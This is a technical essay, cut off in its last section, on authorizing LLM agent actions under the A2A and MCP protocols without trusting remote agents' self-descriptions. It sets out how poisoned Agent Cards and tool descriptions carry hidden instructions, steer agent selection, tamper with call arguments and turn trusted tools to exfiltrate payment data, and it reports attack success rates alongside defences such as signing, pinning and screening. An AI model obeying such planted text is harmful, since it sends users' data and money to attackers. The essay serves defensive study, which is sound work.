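# Authorizing an LLM agent's actions without relying on what remote agents and tools say about themselves

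## Remote agents, their cards and the decision to act

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending a message or making a payment, and other software carries them out. Increasingly, the agent that takes the user's task, called the orchestrator, hands part of it to a remote agent, which another party runs and makes available over a network. The orchestrator can also call tools, which are functions that a server makes available to the model. Most of what the orchestrator knows about a remote agent or tool comes from a description published by the party that provides it. The model reads this description as text alongside the user's request, then proposes an action. Authorization is the decision whether to allow that action, and it fails when an unknown party can determine what it receives by how it describes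 itself.

These descriptions usually follow one of two open protocols. Google published the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 150 organizations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). In A2A, the description is an Agent Card, written in JSON, a text format that programs can parse. In Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, the description is a tool definition. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools, dating from November 2024 to February 2026, in public MCP repositories.

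### From the user's request to the remote agent

A user asks an orchestrator to book a flight from San Francisco to New York. The orchestrator holds the user's name, itinerary and payment card. It has no booking service of its own, so it looks for a remote agent that sells flights.

A2A leaves open how that search works. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists three ways to find a card: a fixed path on the agent's domain (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`), a curated registry, or a preconfigured address. Registry search results can still depend on the publisher's wording. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* describes a registry that indexes the skills in each card for keyword search, so a publisher can make an agent more likely to appear in searches for "flights" by including that word in the card's skills.

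The orchestrator then downloads the card over HTTPS or uses a stored copy, since the specification encourages caching. After logging in, it may also fetch an extended card that lists more skills. The server can vary the extended card by client, so two orchestrators may hold different cards for the same agent.

In the next step, which matters most for security, the orchestrator copies the card's free text into the model's context window, the text the model reads before producing its next output. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) places the trust boundary at this step, because from here on the model reasons partly from an outsider's words. The model compares the text with the task and picks an agent. This is the card's intended use. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents the card as the way a client agent finds the best agent for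 a job. No person needs to look at the card during this process.

Once the model has chosen, ordinary code takes over. The client must pick the first interface in the card's ordered list that uses a transport it supports, and use the address in that entry. It obtains the credentials the card's authentication schemes require, through a channel outside the protocol, and attaches them to every request. Then it sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The remote agent either replies with a message or opens a task, which is a record with an identifier and a state that both sides can follow until the work ends.

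The specification illustrates a longer exchange with a flight booking. The client first asks for a flight without giving details. The server puts the task into a state that signals missing input and asks for the two cities, and the client supplies San Francisco and New York. The server could ask for the passenger's name, a passport number or a payment card in the same way, since these replies are free text. Another state signals that the remote agent needs authorization, such as an access token for another service or a person's approval of a destructive step. The orchestrator can meet that request itself or, if it is working for another agent, pass the request up to that agent. The protocol deliberately hides the remote agent's plans and tools. Choosing the booking agent is therefore only the first of several decisions, and what the user could lose depends mostly on the later ones.

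Much of the security literature dates from 2025 and uses older names for these steps. In *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the client fetches `agent.json` and calls `tasks.send`. In version 1.0 of the protocol, these are `agent-card.json` and `SendMessage`. Early cards also had a single address instead of the ordered list in current cards.

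### What an Agent Card contains

A version 1.0 card has 14 top-level fields, eight of which are required. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, lists the same 14 fields and the same eight as required. In the table, "in part" means that the field is structured but can contain free text.

| Field | Required | Free text | Contents, and what they steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | yes | yes | The agent's name; the model reads it when choosing |
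| `description` | yes | yes | The agent's purpose; the model reads it when choosing |
| `supportedInterfaces` | yes | no | Ordered addresses, each with a transport and protocol version; sets where messages go |
| `version` | yes | no | Version of the agent |
| `capabilities` | yes | in part | Streaming, notifications, extended card, protocol extensions; an extension can oblige the client to comply with its rules |
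| `defaultInputModes` | yes | no | Media types that the agent accepts |
| `defaultOutputModes` | yes | no | Media types that the agent returns |
| `skills` | yes | yes | What the agent offers, with names, descriptions, tags and sample requests; drives selection |
| `provider` | no | yes | The publisher's name and website |
| `documentationUrl` | no | no | Link to further documentation |
| `securitySchemes` | no | in part | Authentication methods; sets which credentials the client obtains, and sometimes from where |
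| `securityRequirements` | no | no | Which of those methods and scopes a request needs |
| `signatures` | no | no | Cryptographic signatures over the card |
| `iconUrl` | no | no | Link to an icon |

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mark four fields as free text: the name, description, skills and provider. They leave out the descriptions that each protocol extension and security scheme can carry, which Google Cloud lists as plain strings. An orchestrator that filters only the four marked fields and passes the rest of the card to the model unchecked would still let through free text written by the publisher.

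The skills are the most detailed part of the card and the easiest to read too much into. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", a set of behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed. A skill called "book flights" may therefore look like a function with known behaviour, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with a request, and neither does any other field in the card.

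Some fields in the card affect the client's software without passing through the model. One is the agent's address, which the field's definition asks to be an absolute HTTPS address in production but does not tie to the domain that served the card. Another is the list of authentication schemes, where an OAuth scheme (OAuth is the common web standard for delegated access) includes the address of the server that gives the client its token. If a system keeps the card's prose away from the model but follows these fields automatically, the publisher can still choose where data and credentials are sent.

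The publisher supplies all of the card's 14 fields, and none records what the user has agreed to. A signature can tie a card to whoever holds the signing key and show that nobody has altered the text since it was signed, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims.

### Tool definitions in MCP

An MCP server gives the client a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema that specifies a call's arguments and their types. It may also have annotations, which are hints that the tool only reads, that it may destroy data, that repeating a call changes nothing further, or that it reaches systems beyond a closed set. The host, the program that runs the model, shows these definitions to the model. The model writes a structured call, and the host executes it and adds the result to the context,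 where it can influence the next step.

An MCP tool's name and description serve the same purpose as the skills on an A2A agent card. The tool's schema is stricter than anything in A2A, where a message can be a single sentence, and this strictness also influences the model. If a flight-booking tool requires a payment card number, a model trying to complete the call will look for one. Schemas can also include free-text descriptions of individual arguments. The server's author writes the tool's annotations, and the MCP specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

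Cards, tool descriptions, schemas and annotations all have the same standing in authorization. They are remote metadata, meaning information that a remote agent or tool server publishes about itself.

### Authentication, authorization and admission

A2A provides for authentication in both directions. The client should check the server's certificate, which shows that the server controls its domain, and the server must authenticate every request it receives. These checks establish who the other party is, but they don't show whether it is honest or competent.

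Authorization determines whether an action is allowed. Surapani and colleagues stress that a valid token is not enough, because an agent can hold a genuine credential and still lack the user's permission for a particular action. The A2A specification treats authorization mainly as the server's responsibility. The server checks the caller's identity and applies its own policies, which may take into account the requested skill, the data involved or the token's scopes. Those policies protect the remote agent's resources from the client. The user's side, not the booking agent's policies, must determine whether the orchestrator may hand over the user's card number.

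Guirao Aguilera and colleagues frame their work on cards in terms of admission, the decision whether an agent may be used at all. If the orchestrator admits a malicious agent, later steps of the task are exposed to that agent, and if it turns away honest ones, the work does not get done. Admission is useful and takes fairly little work, since one verdict can serve for many tasks. But the orchestrator decides before any message exists, so it cannot take a message's contents into account.

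Action-time authorization is the decision, made just before a specific tool call or message happens, whether it may go ahead. Surapani and colleagues build their whole review around this moment. They define a tool invocation broadly, as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or retrieve something. Reads count because a search query can disclose what the user wanted to keep private. On this view, an orchestrator may admit the booking agent and send it a route and a date, but still be refused when it tries to send the payment card.

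### The security ideas behind the decision

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model will process, so that the model acts on them as if they came from its user or operator. Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023. In this form, the attacker plants the instructions in content that the model will retrieve later, such as an Agent Card, rather than sending them to the model directly.

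The confused deputy problem is much older. Norman Hardy described it in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file in that directory that held the company's billing records. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the records. The compiler had authority from one source and instructions from another, and it had no way to keep them separate when it wrote the file.

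An orchestrator that carries a user's payment card while reading strangers' descriptions is in the same position as the compiler in the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of that problem, in which untrusted content directs an agent that holds the user's authority. On this view, a defence needs something outside the model to check whose permission an action rests on, rather than only a model that falls for bad text less often. That check should hold even when the model has been fooled.

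Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out two principles for such a check in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job needs. An orchestrator that is still comparing fares doesn't need a card number, and it can't leak a number it doesn't have. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that if a system saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, the authority may have changed since. A system relies on such a remembered result when it treats an agent's admission as permission for whatever the orchestrator later sends it.

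### The question about the booking agent

Suppose the search finds one booking agent, which neither the user nor the orchestrator has dealt with before. Its card passes every schema check and lists a flight-booking skill, an HTTPS address and an authentication scheme. The certificate is valid. The orchestrator will propose sending the agent separate messages, first with the route and dates to get a fare, then with the passenger's name, and then with the payment card details.

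Each proposal goes to an authorizer, the component that returns allow, ask for confirmation or deny. The proposals should not all get the same answer, because a route and a date reveal something about the user's plans, while a card number lets the recipient take money. The user asked for a flight but did not name this seller, set a price or say who could have the card number. The remote agent's description of itself may seem to fill those gaps, for example by presenting the company as an accredited travel partner that routinely takes payment in advance. Both claims could be true, but the authorizer has no evidence for either beyond that description.

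The authorization decision is whether the orchestrator may send this message, which contains payment card details, to this address now, for this user and this booking. Nothing the booking agent has published about itself can count as a reason to allow it.

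## How a false card leads to an unauthorized action

The publisher of a false card cannot reach the user's payment card or files directly, so an attack has to work through the orchestrator. This requires four conditions. Text from an outsider enters the model's context. Partly because of that text, the model picks an agent or writes a tool call. The runtime, the software that carries out the model's calls, executes the call with whatever access the user gave the orchestrator. No component checks whether the user permitted the action.

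When the text is in a tool's description, researchers call the attack tool poisoning, a name the security company Invariant Labs introduced in April 2025. Researchers have measured tool poisoning more thoroughly than false Agent Cards, so the best numbers come from MCP. Those numbers apply to A2A only to the extent that the two protocols share the mechanism.

### From a hotel agent's card to the payment data

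Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* follows all four events in a simulated hotel booking. Keysight, which sells network-testing products, built an orchestrator with five tools for fetching web resources, sending data to outside addresses, passing tasks to remote agents, listing the available tools and running Python code.

The orchestrator downloaded and stored the cards of its remote agents before any user made a request. One card, for a hotel-booking agent, had instructions to the model hidden in its description. A user then asked for a room and supplied a name, a city, dates and payment card details. The orchestrator put the request, its own instructions, every stored card and the list of tools into one prompt, and asked the model which agent should do the job and in what steps.

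The model planned two calls. The first sent the whole booking, including payment details, to an outside address given in the card's description. The second delegated the booking to the hotel agent as usual. The orchestrator carried out both. Each call was well formed and used an approved tool, and because the delegation still went ahead, the user had little reason to suspect anything. Keysight captured the network traffic at each stage but does not name the model or give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can succeed but not how often it would.

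The first event in the chain is normal behaviour in A2A, and Cohen's conference talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* locates the protocol's weakness there. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined the source code of eleven frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents, and found that all of them copy tool descriptions into the model's context without validating them. MCP sets no limit on a description's length or content. Argument descriptions and tool results also reach the model, so a malicious server has several chances to influence one task.

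### Who checks that the user agreed

In Keysight's system, the orchestrator sent network requests directly from the model's plan, and nothing compared the destination of the payment data with what the user had asked for. Other systems also lack this check, partly because the organizations that could add it disagree about who should. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five vulnerability reports with four organizations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit said the host's review of tool calls is the protection against tools whose descriptions change after approval. LangChain's maintainers said their library should pass on what the server sends. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, said their software treats MCP servers as trusted.

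The MCP maintainers have a point, since the host can still stop a call. But a host built on one of these frameworks has no such review unless the framework offers it and the developer turns it on. Agno, one of the eleven, can ask the user to confirm a tool call before it runs. Shaikh and Montaruli do not count this as a defence against poisoning, because it does not examine the description that prompted the call. That matters less for authorization, because a user who sees the real action and refuses it stops the attack, whatever caused the call.

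A user may approve a call without seeing everything it will send. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven MCP clients, five of which had no static validation of the tool metadata they received. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument of a call in their approval dialogs, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long values. Stolen credentials could therefore be in the dialog but out of view when the user clicked to approve. People who approve many calls a day also tend to stop reading the dialogs.

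An orchestrator can comply fully with the A2A specification and still send confidential data to an agent that lies about its skills. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned version 1.0 into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks by parties that obey every rule and switch on every optional safeguard. They found eleven. In one, an agent advertises skills it lacks, receives tasks containing confidential data and returns invented results, all without causing a protocol error. The study analyzes the specification and does not measure attack rates on running systems.

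### The model chooses the wrong agent

A false card can do three kinds of damage, and a check that stops one may miss the others. In the simplest case, the task goes to the wrong agent.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes how a consultant at the security company tested a false card with four dummy agents on one machine. One agent repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth agent's card claimed that it could do everything well and included an instruction always to choose it. The orchestrator's model was instructed to pick the most suitable agent from the cards. When it was asked for the value of a pound in dollars, its reasoning identified the currency converter as made for this task, but it picked the fourth agent for its supposed breadth. LevelBlue presents the card as a way to win every task, but reports only that one query and doesn't name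 the model. Because the card combined a false claim with an instruction, the test can't separate their effects.

An agent that wins a task this way receives the user's request and can answer falsely, for instance by slightly altering an exchange rate. In the flight booking, it would at first learn only the route and dates.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attempted a systematic measurement in *A2ASecBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They built an orchestrator and three remote agents from the A2A project's official samples, adapted them to travel, healthcare and finance, and wrote 1,800 tasks, 300 of them harmless. Two of their six attacks involve cards. The other four use requests that make agents loop, tasks that stall on purpose, links to internal addresses, and scripts hidden in returned documents.

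In the first attack, AgentCard spoofing, a model had to choose one card for a task from among a genuine card and ten near-copies. Each copy differed from the genuine card in one detail, such as a Cyrillic letter in the name, an extra domain in the address or a higher version number. The attack counted as successful if the model chose any copy. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 82.0% of the time in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance.

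Those figures are less alarming when compared with random choice. With *k* copies beside one genuine card, a random pick is a copy with probability *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Copies beside the genuine card | Success rate that Li and colleagues report | Rate expected from a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 (main test) | 82–83% | 91% |

The success rates mostly follow the number of copies. They show only that models have trouble telling an original card from a copy by reading it, not that false cards attract models. With some of the changes, nobody could tell which card is the original, since one with version 1.0.1 looks as genuine as one with 1.0.0. This result is weaker than the "highly effective" attack the paper describes, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the name on an agent's card when deciding whether to release data to it.

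The second card attack, capability cloaking, needs no suspicious text. Li and colleagues placed one agent with an ordinary card among honest ones and gave it hidden instructions to fabricate results and inflate every number. They report that the system did not notice the agent in any trial, although the instructions also required a banner labeling the data as fabricated. Scores on harmless tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The direct harm is a bad answer, which becomes an authorization problem when the orchestrator acts on it, for example by paying a fare that the agent made up.

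### The orchestrator sends the wrong data

The model can also choose the right recipient or tool and get the contents of the call wrong. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of tests of this in *MCPTox*, using 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools in total. In each test, they added one poisoned tool to the list in the model's prompt, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which calls it made. They report 1,348 test cases, although their counts by type of attack add up to 1,497. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid outputs on average.

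The poisoned tool never had to run, because its description contained a rule for using other tools, and the model applied that rule to a legitimate one. In what Wang and colleagues call parameter tampering, a user might ask the model to email a colleague, and the model calls the correct email tool but uses a recipient from the poisoned description. This type of attack succeeded 46.7% of the time, more often than the other two types in the benchmark. The researchers suggest that it is hard for a model to catch because only one value in the call differs from the request.

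Shaikh and Montaruli also found their highest success rate in an attack on arguments, a class they call parameter binding, which succeeded in 108 of 208 counted runs (51.9%). The run count corresponds to one scenario repeated across frameworks and models, so the finding supports the earlier result but adds little breadth.

A permission that specifies only the tool does not block calls with altered arguments. If the user has allowed the orchestrator to send email, it can write to the stranger as well as the colleague. In the flight booking, the orchestrator could send a fare request to the right seller but include a passport number that the search doesn't need, or pay the right amount into the wrong account.

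### The model misuses a trusted tool

In the third kind of damage, the false text makes the model use another tool that the user or operator already trusts for the attacker's purpose. In Keysight's demonstration, for example, the orchestrator sent the payment data out through its own tool for sending data, and the hotel agent only had to publish its card.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In one, the poisoned tool's description offers something simple, such as the current time, but says the agent must read a private key before using it. Asking for the time triggers the attack, which succeeded in 36.7% of cases. In the other, the tool is described as a background security check that applies to every file operation. An ordinary request to create a file triggers this version, even though the user never asks for the check, and it succeeded in 26.7% of cases. In both, the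 agent does the damage with a legitimate file-reading tool. The researchers designed the attacks this way partly because a permission system would probably restrict a new, unknown tool, while the trusted one already has access.

Effective malicious tool descriptions read like documentation, which makes them hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Wang and colleagues identify three ingredients: a condition that triggers the action, the action itself and a plausible reason for it. They also tested attack instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, by moving them from tool results into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning switched on, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for their own descriptions. They attribute the failure to the lack of a triggering condition, which left the model with no occasion to act. Adding stock phrases meant to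 override the model's earlier instructions raised the average success rate by only 2.0% to 2.6%.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model produced the malicious call, without checking whether the call had any effect. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the tools. Their agent connected to a legitimate server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. A shared folder held a marked secret, and a separate logging server stood in for the attacker's address. In July 2026, they ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models through the eleven frameworks and, as a baseline, directly through OpenAI's programming interface, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

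Excluding errors and skipped runs, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks (22.9%) succeeded, though the strength of the evidence varies. In 1,371 cases the runtime dispatched the attacker's call, in another 487 a request reached the logging server without the secret, and in 255 the secret arrived, so theft was confirmed in just under 3% of counted runs. That figure probably underestimates real harm, because the set-up prevented many thefts from completing. In 1,067 cases the model called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer, whereas a real attacker could have kept whatever the call contained.

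### How far the rates depend on the model and the attack

Attack success rates differ so much between models that an average is a poor guide for somebody building a particular system. In the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 2 of 465 counted runs and against Amazon Nova Pro in 245 of 493. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
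|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The rates in the older tests by Wang and colleagues had a similarly wide range, from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Switching on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. The researchers concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

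The 2026 results don't support that as a general rule. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is each provider's investment in safety training. They also caution that the best scores in particular may be a poor guide to how a model would handle an attack written specifically for it, because their scenarios come from published techniques and the model may have seen similar attacks in training.

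A model may label an attack as one and still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out only 10 attacks, but in 4 of them it described the text as a prompt injection before sending the data. A safeguard that searched the model's output for such warnings would have found them, but the data would still have been sent unless something also blocked the call.

All of these rates measure what happens after malicious text reaches the model, because the researchers put it there. They don't measure how many cards or tools in circulation contain such text. The averages also depend on the mix of attacks the researchers chose. In the 2026 tests, 26 of the 45 scenarios targeted the description field, where attacks work fairly well, while attacks that hid text in invisible characters failed in all 209 counted runs.

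Shaikh and Montaruli also used only one user request per run, and they acknowledge that their tests underrepresent longer conversations and delegation between agents. The tests therefore omit the later messages of a real booking, including the one with the payment card. Neither of the two A2A demonstrations reports a control run with a harmless agent card in place of the false one, which is a more basic limitation. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a benchmark for longer tasks among several agents, includes this comparison. It pairs runs that use the same model, tools and connections, so that a difference in outcome can be traced to what a participant in the protocol controls.

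### Limits on what the executor will dispatch

The choice of framework made little difference for most of the systems that Shaikh and Montaruli tested. In nine of the twelve configurations, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was higher, at 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code and does little to validate calls.

The two frameworks that did better did not judge whether a description was malicious. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 of the scenarios, the malicious server had copied a legitimate tool's name, so those runs ended before the model read anything. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6% (37 successful attacks in 810 runs). The poisoned descriptions still reached the model, and the model still wrote malicious calls, but AG2's executor, which turns a model's calls into real ones, rarely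 completed the outgoing request. No request from AG2 reached the logging server, and the pattern held for all 18 models. Most of the 37 successful attacks were file reads, which need no outgoing request.

This is the study's most useful result for designing an authorization check, because it separates the calls a model attempts from the calls the system executes. But Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the low rate to the way AG2 happens to connect tools to its executor, and they warn against choosing AG2 for its security, since a different connection would send the same calls. They also didn't measure how many ordinary tasks each framework completed without an attack, so part of AG2's advantage may come from an executor that also fails on legitimate requests.

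Huang and colleagues tested six of their seven clients with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and got different security outcomes. They concluded that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, which appears to contradict Shaikh and Montaruli. However, Huang and colleagues used finished applications, some of which have their own approval dialogs and checks, while Shaikh and Montaruli drove the bare libraries with scripts. An approval dialog or check between the model's call and its effect can change the outcome for every model, but without one the only defence is the model's own resistance, which varies a great deal.

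This happened by accident in AG2's executor. It had no record of what the user had permitted, so it had no basis for treating a payment to a stranger differently from a payment to the airline.

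## What signing and screening a card can establish

An operator can also vet a remote agent before the model reads its card. For the unknown booking agent, the operator could verify a signature on the card, check that the expected program is serving it, compare it with an approved version, and screen its text for manipulation. Each check rules out a particular kind of deception, but a card can pass all of them while the people behind the agent plan to misuse the payment details.

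### Signatures on Agent Cards

A2A added signatures in version 0.3 and settled how to produce and check them in version 1.0, as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. Signatures remain optional and use JSON Web Signature (JWS), a general web standard. The publisher removes the card's `signatures` field, writes the rest in a canonical form with the keys in a fixed order and no spare whitespace, and signs the result with a private key. Two programs can write the same JSON differently, and a signature over one version would fail on the other, so the client puts the card it received into the same canonical form before checking the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the address or even a word of the description since the card was signed.

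HTTPS protects the card only during the connection that delivers it from the server. *Card signing*, a page in the AG2 framework's documentation, points out that a signature travels with the card, so it remains valid after a client stores the card or a registry passes it on. Without a signature, anyone who can replace the card can send the client's calls to another host or remove an authentication requirement. Ghumare describes an attack that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. With signatures, a client that knew the real publisher's key could also reject every copy in the near-copy test by Li and colleagues.

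How much a valid signature proves depends on where the client found the key. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the client use its own store of trusted keys or follow a web address in the signature's header, which the signer chooses. A stranger can therefore create a key, publish it on their own domain and sign a card that carries an airline's name, and the signature will verify. If a client accepts any such key, a valid signature proves only that the key's holder signed the card. If the client also accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can bypass the check by deleting the signature. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card.

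Ghumare treats the decision to delegate work to a key's owner as a separate step, even when the key is known. If an airline's key were in the operator's store, a valid signature would show that the airline published the card and the address in it. A valid signature from the unknown seller shows that the seller wrote its own card. Neither signature shows that the card's description is true or that the user agreed to pay. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also consider an attacker who takes over a legitimate domain and replaces its card. If the attacker also has the signing key, the false card will verify just as the original did.

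### Tying a card to a running program

A company that runs many agents on its own machines has a similar problem, because any program on the network could publish a card that falsely identifies it as the payment processor. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a remedy in Kagenti, experimental software that manages agents on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of machines.

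Kagenti uses SPIFFE, a framework that gives each running program a cryptographic identity made up of a trust domain, a namespace and the service account the program runs under. When an agent starts, a helper program obtains a certificate for that identity and signs the card with the matching key. Kagenti then checks the certificate against the platform's list of trusted issuers and compares the identity with the one it expects for that card. If a look-alike running under a different service account serves an exact copy of the payment processor's card, the comparison fails. In audit mode, Kagenti records the failure but still trusts the card for discovery. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and can cut off the program's network traffic.

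Red Hat acknowledges that an attacker who compromised the software's build system could put an altered card into the genuine program, and the check would still pass. Its engineers are exploring a second signature, made at build time, to prevent this. The method also needs a platform that issues the identities, so it suits a company's own agents better than an outside booking service.

In Kagenti, an optional component grants network permissions based on an identity check. Agents with verified signatures get a permissive network policy, while the others are restricted to the traffic that manages the cluster. Red Hat calls this coarse-grained and wants to add rules about which callers may reach which agent, for example that only the finance team's programs may call the payment agent. Such rules would be a clear improvement, but they would still not control what a message may contain.

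### Catching changes after approval

A signature doesn't show whether a card has changed since somebody approved it, because the publisher can sign the new version with the same key. In an MCP rug pull attack, a provider wins approval for a harmless tool and then alters it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes extending the protocol so that the client records what it approved.

The provider signs the whole tool definition, including the schema, the version number and the permissions the tool needs. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the definition's content. The client recomputes the hash whenever it encounters the tool again. If the content has changed under the same version number, or the version number has gone up, the user must approve the tool again. Local policy determines what happens if the server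 offers an older version. The definition can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its server accepts, so that a change to the contract forces a new version.

These hashes could fail to detect the paper's example of a rug pull. A wallpaper tool asks for internet access and permission to change the desktop background. Some weeks after approval, the provider changes the server code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The provider keeps the old name and version number. If the definition and the API contract also stay the same, nothing that the client hashed has changed. An API contract describes the form of requests and replies, not everything the server does with them, and the provider itself supplies the contract's hash.

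Bhatt and colleagues also propose checking every tool call against a policy. In this example, protection would depend on that check, which could deny the wallpaper tool access to the documents folder. They published code to show that the design is feasible but did not measure how well it stops attacks.

Simpler forms of pinning, which means holding a tool to an approved version, already exist. One example in *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) is MCP-Scan from Invariant Labs, which inspects configurations and tool descriptions before anything runs and pins trusted tools. The researchers compared 13 defences with 49 attacks and judged that 11 cover tool poisoning, while only two cover the unauthorized use of a resource. They based these counts on what each defence is in a position to stop, not on tests, but the counts suggest that developers have put much more work into inspecting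 tools than into controlling what agents do with them.

An A2A client could use pinning too. Under the protocol's caching rules, when a stored card expires, the client asks the server whether it has changed and downloads the new one if so. With pinning, the client would hash the canonical form of each card that the operator approves and hold any changed card for review.

### Screening what the card says

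Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SecCard to examine what a card means, which signatures and hashes don't do. It checks the card in three layers before the orchestrator's model reads it.

The first layer discards any card that lacks one of the eight required fields. The second uses fixed rules to check for instructions, superlatives and unsupported figures, references to credentials or money transfers, suspicious addresses, disguised characters, very long descriptions, and skills that share little vocabulary with the agent's stated purpose. Each finding adds to the card's score, and a card counts as suspicious at 3 points and malicious at 8.

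In the third layer, a separate LLM judges whether the card is benign, suspicious or malicious. It has no tools or memory, so a deceptive card can cause a false verdict but can't make the LLM send data anywhere. SecCard doesn't specify how to combine the rules with the LLM's verdict, so the operator has to decide which results block an agent and which require a person to review its card.

The researchers designed the layers around ten kinds of manipulation:

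| Aim | Attack | How it works | Main detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win selection | Indirect injection | Gives the orchestrator's model explicit instructions | LLM judge |
| Win selection | Ranking manipulation | Makes exaggerated or unsupported claims | LLM judge |
| Win selection | Evaluator manipulation | Asks automated checkers for a favourable verdict | LLM judge |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | Lists skills that differ from what the agent does | LLM judge |
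| Misrepresent abilities | Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless alone but risky together | LLM judge |
| Misrepresent abilities | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills that don't fit the agent's purpose | Rules and LLM judge |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with look-alike characters or unusual encodings | Rules |
| Evade detection | Context pollution | Surrounds the manipulation with harmless filler | Rules |
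| Evade detection | URL pivot | Directs the client to an unintended address | Rules |
| Evade detection | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing or contradictory | Rules |

A real card for a cryptocurrency agent shows why the researchers wanted both rules and LLM judges. Its marketing claims included an instruction to readers to recommend the agent above others. The rules rated the card suspicious because of its superlatives and an unsupported accuracy figure. The LLM judges rated the card malicious because they identified the instruction as an attempt to steer the orchestrator's choice.

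Skill deception is harder to detect from text. A card that lists flight booking can match an honest competitor's word for word even if the server behind it only collects credit card numbers. A judge can catch a claim that looks implausible or contradicts another part of the card, but it can't catch a false claim that is plausible and consistent with the rest.

SecCard gives the judge a card's name, description, provider, addresses and skills, and cuts this input at 6 KB. That limit is enough for the complete content of more than 95% of the real cards in the study. If the orchestrator's model reads more of a card than the judge did, an attacker can put the manipulation in the unscreened part, so the orchestrator should pass on only the text that the judge examined.

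### Testing the judges on real and altered cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for cards on 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web index and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. Their search could not reach private registries, so it is weak evidence of how many agents companies use internally.

Two annotators labelled every card independently and agreed on 300 of the 310. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussion, they settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. They worked only from the text and did not test the agents, so "benign" describes the card and not the service behind it.

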